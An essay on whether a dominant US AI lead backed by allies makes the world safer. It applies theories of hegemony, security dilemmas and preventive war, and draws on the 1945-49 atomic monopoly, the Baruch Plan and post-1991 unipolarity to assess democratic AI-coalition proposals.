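# Does a Single Dominant AI Power, with Its Allies, Make the World Safer?

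## The question and the terms it is argued in

In international relations, hegemony (or unipolarity) is a distribution of power in which one state is far stronger than any rival. AI hegemony is a lead of that kind in artificial intelligence, and the military, economic and political power that comes with it. The United States is the only country close to this position. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable models, known as frontier models, and only Chinese developers are close behind. Many American officials, executives and strategists want the US to hold or widen this lead and bring its allies together in support of it. Critics reply that trying to do so will start an arms race, tempt a rival to attack before it falls too far behind, and give one government more power than anyone can check.

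This debate often mixes three separate claims: that one power will lead in AI, that it should try to lead, and that everyone else will be safer if it succeeds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as a sign of the mood in Washington. The slogan is only about what the winner gains.

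A country can also lead without much of a strategy. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. Companies looking for customers paid for most of the American lead. A policy that is sensible for Washington also may not make the world safer. If the only alternative were a Chinese lead, an American government might reasonably race, but the result might still be more dangerous than if neither country had raced. The answer therefore depends on whether American dominance is compared with Chinese dominance, two roughly equal powers, or an agreement by both to go slower. The case for American leadership is usually strongest against Chinese dominance and much weaker against the other alternatives.

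### Two theories of a dominant state

Robert Gilpin, an American political economist, gave the argument for a dominant state its fullest form in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). Gilpin assumed that a state tries to overturn the international order when it expects to gain more than it will lose by trying. While one state is clearly dominant, no other state expects to gain from a challenge, so the order holds. The dominant state sets the rules on trade and territory. Others go along partly because they get security and open markets, and partly because of the dominant state's prestige, Gilpin's term for a reputation for power that spares a state from having to use it. Scholars call this family of arguments hegemonic stability theory, but Gilpin did not expect the stability to last. In his account, the costs of running the order rise faster than the means to pay for them and power spreads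 to other states, until one of them finds a challenge worthwhile, and a great war has usually decided the outcome.

William Wohlforth was more optimistic in "The Stability of a Unipolar World" (1999), written when the United States had no serious competitor. He argued that a very large lead removes the main cause of great-power war, the contest for first place, because no other state can hope to win it. The leader can also restrain quarrels among lesser powers. Geography helps the American lead last, because oceans separate the US from the other large states, while any challenger in Europe or Asia has neighbours who would worry about it before they worried about the US. Wohlforth's argument applies only to a lead too great for the other states to offset even by combining. A state with a smaller lead gets none of these benefits and may be in the most dangerous position of all, because it can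 alarm its rivals but not discourage them from competing.

Kenneth Waltz reached the opposite conclusion. *Theory of International Politics* (1979) starts from the absence of any government above states. Each state has to look after itself, and since none can be sure how a much stronger one will behave in ten years, concentrated power is a threat whatever its owner intends. States therefore balance by building up their own strength or joining others, and when they are free to choose they tend to join the weaker side. In "Structural Realism after the Cold War" (2000), Waltz called unipolarity the least durable arrangement of power, because dominant states take on too much abroad and even a restrained one makes others nervous. Waltz thought the safest arrangement was two great powers, each with a single rival to watch and neither dependent on unreliable allies. Segal describes today's AI world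 as bipolar in this sense, so on Waltz's view the present situation is not a problem that American dominance would solve.

Wohlforth could grant that weaker states dislike domination. The dispute is over whether they are in a position to resist it. In AI, balancing would mean making chips, training models, copying the leader's work or pooling resources with others. Allies may want to do this as much as rivals. Segal reports that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to gain an advantage in some part of the technology so that they depend less on Washington and Beijing, but doubts that they will manage it if frontier models continue to need enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital.

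### How a lead can cause a war that neither side wants

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind and all may end up worse off. Robert Jervis's "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) argues that its severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, is plainly defensive, so building one alarms nobody. Where attack is easier and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, even two states that want only to be left alone will arm against each other.

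Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reports that in October 2026 GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The same skill can repair a flaw or exploit it, so an inspector could not tell from the model which use its owner intended. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier in general. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who fear that it will, for instance through new biological weapons. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*,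 expects AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to take.

James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) examines why rational governments go to war. War destroys things, so there should always be some division of the stakes that both sides prefer to fighting. One of Fearon's explanations for their failure to agree on one is that each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to bluff. Another, more important for AI, is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to a bargain it will later have the power to break.

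Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each over the long run, with a tenth of that value coming this year. Each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins, and today each has an even chance of winning. Fighting now is therefore worth 40 to each (half of 100, minus 10), so both prefer an even split, which is worth 50. But from next year one of them will win any war nine times out of ten. The other state would then gain nothing by fighting, since a one-in-ten chance at the remaining 90 is worth 9 and it would lose 10 in the war, so the stronger state could demand everything that is left. The stronger state would willingly promise now to keep the even split, because it too would lose 10 in a war, but no court could enforce the promise. The most it can hand over before the balance shifts is this year's tenth, which is worth 10. The declining state attacks now because fighting is worth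 40 to it, more than the 10 it can be sure of getting in peace.

Fearon's general condition for such a preventive war is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where the disputed good is worth 1 in each period, p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both give to the next period compared with this one. A large, fast shift in the odds makes the left side big. Patience makes the right side small. Nobody in the model is aggressive or mistaken, and the declining state need not even fear an attack: what it wants to avoid is the peace it would have to accept later.

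A government that expects a rival to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work) first is in the declining state's position. Wohlforth and Fearon can both be right, because Wohlforth described a world in which one state is already far ahead, while Fearon's danger arises as a state is pulling ahead. The United States became dominant in the 1990s because the Soviet Union collapsed, so it largely avoided that dangerous period. An AI leader would have to overtake a nuclear-armed China that could see it happening.

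### Decisive strategic advantage

The danger of the transition to AI dominance depends on how much power the leader would gain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all others and keep doing so. A better AI model gives its owner this advantage only if the owner can turn it into power over other states before they catch up.

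AI could produce such a lead mainly because it now helps to build AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the chief executive of Anthropic, dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of models. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up without agreeing to slow down. At that rate, a rival six months behind would be missing what used to be five years of progress. The gap may also widen because the leader has more computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast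 even if their models were equally good.

However, rivals can easily copy the leader's work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy datasets months later at a fraction of the price, and read about methods that others have already paid to prove. The essay cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation halves that lead. American companies are trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic reports early evidence that its new safeguards have cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Theft would let rivals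 catch up even faster. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another state can steal the models or the methods behind them, and leading laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined government.

The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues that a lead of three to six months in AI means almost nothing militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology. Both sides face this delay, so the advantage depends on which absorbs AI faster, and the slower side could waste a much longer lead. Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, goes further and doubts that even human-level general AI would be decisive. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was a gamble that quicker French and British generals could have punished. A cleverer planner might choose a better gamble, but it could still fail. Even the best hacker has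 no reliable way into a computer that is not connected to anything. In Ukraine, each advance in drones has led to countermeasures such as jamming and netting. Weisiger thinks nuclear weapons would still deter an attack on any state that has them. The United States failed in Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military strength.

These are good reasons to expect less than total victory from a modest lead, but they are weaker if the lead grows very fast. The two armies in Ukraine adapt at roughly the same speed, so the comparison no longer holds if one side gets ten years of new weapons in a single year. Segal is surely right that superintelligence is not guaranteed, but nobody can rule out that kind of acceleration on the evidence of past wars.

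The expectation of a decisive AI advantage might cause a war even if no country could ever attain one. Weisiger concludes that preventive war over AI should be unlikely as long as leaders don't believe the more dramatic claims about it, but some evidently do. Rendall and colleagues point out that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to use force in a crisis. In Fearon's model, too, the declining state acts on the shift in power it expects.

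### How far ahead the United States was in late 2026

The easiest gap to measure is the one between the best American models, which are closed, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, so the figure depends a good deal on the date chosen. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

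Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI has published several, and so have two government testing bodies: CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Date | Source | What it compared with the closed frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general ability | about 3 months |
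| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several kinds of test | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* On a general index, the model trailed only the newest American releases, though by Raschka's method it was still 95 days behind. British and American government testers then tested it on hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it never took full control of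 the target program in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A government worried about cyberattacks and one worried about market share could therefore reasonably disagree about how far ahead the US was.

All these figures are based on models that outsiders can use. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds about two months to the American lead. But China has unreleased models too. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. No public test covers the AI that armed forces have built into their weapons and command systems,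 where a decisive advantage would have to appear.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Parrack puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one. He thinks this matters more than a lead of a few months in research, because chips are harder to copy than ideas and can run more AI workers as well as train better models. Segal's figures for May 2025 give a ratio of five to one, with the United States holding 75 per cent of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters and China 15 per cent, but they are now old and don't measure the same thing as Parrack's. China is short of computing power partly because of American controls on chip exports.

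On this evidence, the United States has a real lead in models and a commanding one in chips, but neither amounts to the preponderance Wohlforth had in mind. No one in Washington seems to know how large a lead would. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people there how far ahead was far enough and getting no clear answer except that a larger lead was better.

### Five tests

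Whether a lead makes others safer is too broad a question to ask about a single episode. It breaks down into five narrower questions, and their answers can conflict. For example, a policy that holds back a rival may also frighten an ally.

1. How does the rival respond? Waltz would expect it to build its own chips and models and look for partners. Wohlforth would expect it to give up the contest, provided the lead is large enough. It might also bargain.
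2. Does the risk of war rise or fall? Here the speed of the shift matters as much as its size, and so does what each government believes about it.
3. Are allies more secure? They may gain protection and access to better technology than they could build. They also come to depend on a supplier that can cut them off.
4. Who can check the leader? Rivals and allies do some of this from outside. At home it falls to courts, legislatures and voters, and in AI also to the companies, which own the models and understand them better than any regulator does.
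5. How carefully do developers build the technology? Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be as large as possible so that they have room to slow down and make their models safe. Rendall and colleagues expect the effort to stay ahead to wear safety standards away, with the risk that humans lose control of the result. Amodei's argument works only if the leader at some point decides it is far enough ahead to spend some of the lead, and Qian found nobody who could say when that would be.

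## American dominance after 1945 and after 1991

The United States has twice held the kind of lead that AI strategists now want. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs, and after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 it was the only great power. Supporters of American leadership in AI tend to cite the later period (Amodei calls the result he hopes for an "eternal 1991"), while critics tend to cite the nuclear arms race that followed the earlier one.

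### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official figures, which are lower than those in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard collection of historical statistics.

| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
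|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

About a month after Hiroshima, American air planners wanted at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466. By the official count, the US did not have 123 until 1949, the year its nuclear monopoly ended. Only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew the size of the stockpile, according to extracts in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Brien McMahon, the senator who wrote most of the 1946 law on atomic energy, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Voters could hardly judge a strategy that depended on the size of a stockpile kept secret from them.

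American leaders expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union more accommodating. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman expected a great geopolitical advantage and did not foresee how angrily Stalin would react. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, the month of the Hiroshima bombing. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took a hard line at first but had become more cooperative by December 1945. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) attributes this change to Byrnes finding that the bomb did not help him bargain with the Soviets. The bomb also did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the blockade of West Berlin that June. Truman responded to the blockade with an airlift. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though none of them could carry an atomic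 bomb. The American atomic monopoly may be part of the reason Stalin let the supply planes through, but nobody can prove that it was.

One explanation for these meagre results is that the United States was not dominant. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro does not count these years as unipolar, and he notes in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the Soviet army was unquestionably stronger on land in Europe and Asia. Only the United States had the atomic bomb, but it had too few bombs to offset that army. A country that alone had some remarkable AI system could likewise go years without being dominant.

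### The Baruch Plan

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised in September 1944 that the American and British atomic lead would last three or four years at most. They thought only international agreements could then bring security (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). In March 1946 a State Department committee developed this idea into a detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which was mostly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

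The report doubted that inspectors could catch a government misusing its own nuclear plants, so it proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, own every uranium mine and every facility that could make bomb material. States could run only harmless reactors, under licence. The agency would spread its facilities among many countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages once the agency existed.

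Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to negotiate, and Baruch changed the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946. His version left mining and refining to private companies and required that violators always be punished, with no member of the Security Council able to veto the punishment. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the agency could ensure that nobody else could build a bomb.

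Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months, and discuss enforcement afterwards. His proposal kept the Security Council veto and left each country to punish violators under its own laws. Neither government changed its position in the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. At the end of December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan had no chance because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

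Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered little. As critics said at the time, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could only threaten war, and they could do that without the Security Council's permission. The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to give up both at the start. The United States could then have abandoned the plan and kept both the information and all its bombs. This is another form of Fearon's commitment problem, since nothing could bind the United States to disarm at the last stage.

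A fairer plan probably wouldn't have worked either. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection in November 1946, but interprets his approval as an attempt to look reasonable while the Soviet bomb project continued. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up a bomb of his own. Zaidi and Dafoe find the American side hardly more sincere by mid-1946. They also doubt that any inspection could have been thorough enough to reassure Washington without seeming like a mortal threat to Stalin.

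The Baruch Plan's failure still counts against the hope that a leading power can write the rules while it is ahead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals will never see a scheme as fair if it locks in one nation's advantage. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers agreed on only after each could destroy the other.

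### Why the United States did not attack first

The United States was the declining state in Fearon's sense from 1945, because its atomic monopoly was bound to end. Some American officials raised the idea of attacking first. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly power's ability to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. Truman disowned the speech, and the Air Force soon suspended the head of its war college, who had boasted that he could wipe out the Soviet atomic bases in a week.

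Few officials felt any hurry before 1949, because they thought the American nuclear monopoly would last for years. Groves expected it to last up to twenty. He believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, and he compared its industry to an oxcart and America's to an automobile. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely get the bomb in 1953. In Fearon's model, a state has little reason to fight now if it expects power to shift slowly.

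American officers also doubted that an attack would bring victory. In May 1949, a committee under General Hubert Harmon reported on the Air Force's plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would neither make the Soviet government surrender nor stop its army from overrunning western Europe. Many officials also thought a surprise attack would be morally wrong. NSC-68, the strategy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in 1950, rejected preventive war because it would be repugnant to Americans and was unlikely to succeed.

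The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, almost exactly when Bush and Conant had predicted. According to a history by Y-12, the American nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, reports from the spy Klaus Fuchs were a key factor. The US government had also helped by publishing, with Groves's support, a semi-technical account of the Manhattan Project, of which the Soviets printed 30,000 copies. But the Soviets needed more than information to build a bomb, and according to one historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, their programme cost more than the American one.

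The United States underestimated Soviet progress toward a bomb, and this error may have helped keep the peace. If Washington had known in 1946 that its nuclear monopoly would last only three more years, more people might have sided with Groves. This accidental protection is weaker with AI, because executives at the leading companies publicly predict drastic advances within a year or two.

After the test, the US looked for a new lead. It exploded a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union had a comparable one by November 1955. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, lists several such American advances, including lighter warheads, longer ranges and better accuracy. The Soviet Union eventually matched them all. By 1960 the American stockpile had reached 18,638 weapons.

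### Britain builds its own bomb

Britain started the first concerted atomic bomb programme, then moved its scientists into the American one as a junior partner. At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war. They told so few people that Congress didn't know about the promise when it passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, in August 1946. The Act forbade Americans to share atomic secrets with any foreign country, including allies. It came too late to keep those secrets from the Soviet Union, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had been sending reports to Moscow for years.

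Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told colleagues that October that he did not want an American secretary of state to talk to any successor of his the way one had just talked to him. He said Britain needed its own bomb, with a Union Jack on it. Prime Minister Clement Attlee and a handful of ministers decided in January 1947 to build one, and Britain tested it off the Australian coast in October 1952. By then Britain had been in NATO for three years, and the United States was pledged to defend it. Despite that protection, Britain still feared depending on American decisions. Other allies had new reason to share that fear after the United States cut them off from two AI models in June 2026.

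The United States resumed full nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could make a hydrogen bomb as well. Britain's ability to build the weapon itself made it a more attractive partner. The McMahon Act had therefore encouraged the spread of nuclear weapons that its supporters wanted to prevent, although in this case to a friendly country.

### War and peace after 1991

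No two great powers fought each other in the two decades after the Soviet collapse, and no state seriously tried to replace the United States. This fits Wohlforth's claim that a large enough lead stops other states from competing for first place. In 1999 he thought the main danger to this order was American withdrawal. But nuclear weapons may explain much of the peace, since the US and the Soviet Union also avoided fighting each other for more than forty years, when neither was dominant.

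Monteiro accepts that unipolarity prevents war between great powers but argues that it encourages other wars. The United States fought in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and was at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended. Those two decades made up less than 10 per cent of the country's history but more than 25 per cent of its years at war. Monteiro also compares three periods since 1816, counting each year of a great power's existence as one "great-power year". The last column below shows the number of calendar years divided by his count of wars.

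| Period | Great powers | Share of great-power years at war | Wars involving a great power | One such war every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | several | 18% | 33 | 4 years |
| 1946–1989 | two | 16% | 3 | 15 years |
| 1990–2011 | one | 59% | 4 | 5.5 years |

Monteiro's method makes the period after 1990 look worse than it was. It averages across the great powers, so a war fought by one of six great powers raises the average less than a war fought by the only one. Per calendar year, wars involving great powers were rarer after 1990 than before 1945, though still much more common than during the Cold War.

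Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, called the figures a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". He replied that the world after 1990 was the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of deaths, or a person's chance of dying in organized violence. These measures are better for judging the safety of the whole world. However, they don't show that American dominance caused the decline in violence, and they would do little to reassure a country that the leading power considers an enemy.

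Monteiro argues that a single dominant power can end up at war with weak states outside its protection. During the Cold War, a weak state that quarrelled with one superpower could look to the other for protection. With only one superpower, a state it does not protect has nobody to turn to and cannot be sure what the superpower will want in ten years. Its best protection is a nuclear weapon, since even the strongest country hesitates to invade a nuclear state. Such a weapon would permanently limit the superpower's freedom of action, so the superpower threatens force to stop the programme. The weak state may refuse, because giving way would leave it permanently exposed, and the superpower may then attack before the weapon is ready. Other states in the same position see the war and conclude that they should hurry to get nuclear weapons of their own.

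After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's foreign minister Tariq Aziz said, "We don't have a patron anymore." North Korea moved slowly towards a bomb in the 1990s, then quickly, Monteiro writes, once the United States began overthrowing governments after 2001. More recently, American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, whereas North Korea has not been invaded since its first nuclear test in 2006. Japan and South Korea could both have built nuclear weapons but stayed under American protection instead. If Monteiro is right, a country that fears an American lead in AI may seek nuclear weapons rather than build its own AI, particularly if it cannot afford the chips.

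Monteiro's mechanism explains some American wars much better than others. Wohlforth praised it and conceded that his own 1999 argument had neglected conflicts with weaker states, but he could not see how it applied to the Taliban, al-Qaeda and the Bush White House. He noted that well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan after their governments had fallen. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, adds that Monteiro pays too little attention to domestic politics when he explains which states the leading power tries to remake. Some of these wars look like choices that a different president might not have made. But a state with no equal is freer to make such choices, which is a large part of Monteiro's worry.

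In his later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro argues that American dominance could last if Washington stayed militarily engaged abroad and accommodated China's economic growth, but that this would involve frequent wars with weaker states. China would have less reason to challenge the existing order if it could grow rich within it. American controls on chip exports go against at least his advice to accommodate China's growth.

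### What carries over to AI

Some of the problems in this history would arise with any technology that governments thought could decide a war, not only nuclear weapons. An inspector with enough access to reassure one government may see enough to alarm the government being inspected. Allies that fear being cut off will want their own supply, and the leading country can badly misjudge how fast its rival is advancing.

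Other parts depended on features of the bomb that AI doesn't share. In 1946 the US government owned the bombs, the factories and the designs, so it could at least offer them to the United Nations. Private companies own the frontier AI models, and the government would have to take control of them before it could make a similar offer. AI is also a general-purpose technology, so a ban on powerful AI would affect most of the economy, whereas Gromyko's proposed ban on atomic weapons would not have. According to Hatz, most scholars avoid calling the whole of AI competition an arms race because AI has so many uses.

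AI is also far easier to copy than the atomic bomb. Even with Fuchs's reports, the Soviet Union needed four years and an enormous industrial effort to follow the United States, while Chinese AI developers are only months behind. Fuchs could only send instructions for building a bomb, but a thief who obtains a model's weights has the finished product. Hatz describes proposals to control chips as governments control uranium, since chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and chip controls cannot undo the release of a model's weights.

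Rivals will also find AI models harder to count than nuclear weapons. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the 1949 Soviet nuclear test within days, and Truman announced the test the next month. A company can train a new model without leaving any such trace. Even an accurate count of models would be less informative than a count of bombs, because one model can run as a few copies or as millions.

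The Cipher Brief has published an argument that the comparison with the race for the bomb is mistaken, because a country either has the bomb or does not, while AI improves by degrees and no single threshold confers a lasting advantage. If so, there will be no AI equivalent of August 1945, and a rival will have less reason to panic over any one American release. But Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after a first strike, and they see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Two AI powers that had drawn level might therefore each still have good reason to keep racing, whereas the superpowers could eventually settle for arsenals that deterred each other.

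Like the American lead of 1991, the atomic monopoly began without the dangerous stage in which a rival could see the leader pulling ahead and still had time to stop it. The United States built its first bombs while the Soviet Union was its ally and was fighting for survival against Germany. China is under no such pressure and can follow much of American AI progress from companies' announcements.

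## The proposal for a leading coalition of democracies

In October 2024 Dario Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about the good AI could do. It included a plan for democracies to pull ahead in AI in full view of China. Amodei called this the entente strategy, a name also used at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Tegmark (2024) attacked the plan the same month in *The Hopium Wars*, reporting that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

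The coalition would first secure its own supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. It would widen its lead by training bigger models quickly and keeping both chips and equipment from its adversaries. It would use that lead, which might be only temporary, to gain clear military superiority. At the same time, it would offer other countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI if they supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete. Amodei hoped the democracies could then make their advantage last.

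Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower launched in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. The precedent is mixed, because India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that ran with American heavy water. The coalition could keep more control over AI by offering its models only over the internet and cutting off anyone who misbehaved. But Chinese developers have used that kind of access to copy American models.

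### Other versions of the plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a starker argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work as well as people. He expected AI to then take over AI research, and a country a few months ahead might have far superhuman systems while its rival's were still roughly human-level. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the military forecasts he drew from this, including billions of drones and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Aschenbrenner concluded that the leading country could defeat even a nuclear-armed rival without serious losses.

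He expected China to compete hard. But once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

That December, four Americans called for a similar coalition with more emphasis on defence. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) wrote that Washington "must now start working very hard with allies to secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Philip Zelikow is a historian and former diplomat, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar then ran the Carnegie Endowment. Their co-authors were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. Amodei thanked Cuéllar and Matheny for comments on an essay he published in 2026, so these plans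 come from a fairly small circle.

The most detailed design is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge. It proposes four complementary institutions. Governments would regulate large training runs on their own territory. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would check that they did. Only states that passed its checks could import the most advanced chips. The United States, its allies and the AI companies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership, at a few heavily guarded sites. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, and then absorb the remaining frontier projects.

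Belfield argues that a joint project would look less adversarial than a purely national one, and other parts of the design might reassure China further. A state would qualify for chips by having certified rules, not by being an American ally, so China could in principle qualify too. Belfield also describes a way to audit a data centre without learning what its chips are computing. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an undeclared training run. If this worked between rival governments, it would ease the inspection problem that the Baruch Plan ran into.

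However, Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the fifth and last phase of the partnership, so China would have to watch the allied project grow through four phases before being offered terms. The design also assumes that progress will keep depending on enormous computing power, and Belfield says the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms could substitute for chips. That assumption looks less certain now that Chinese developers, using far less computing power, have nearly caught up.

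### How Amodei changed the plan in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei still argued mainly for denying China chips. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026, quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026), he wrote that China was several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips. He expected the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years and saw no reason to help Chinese developers during it. In May his company, Anthropic, made the same case, writing that the democracies already had a substantial lead in computing power and mostly needed to avoid squandering it.

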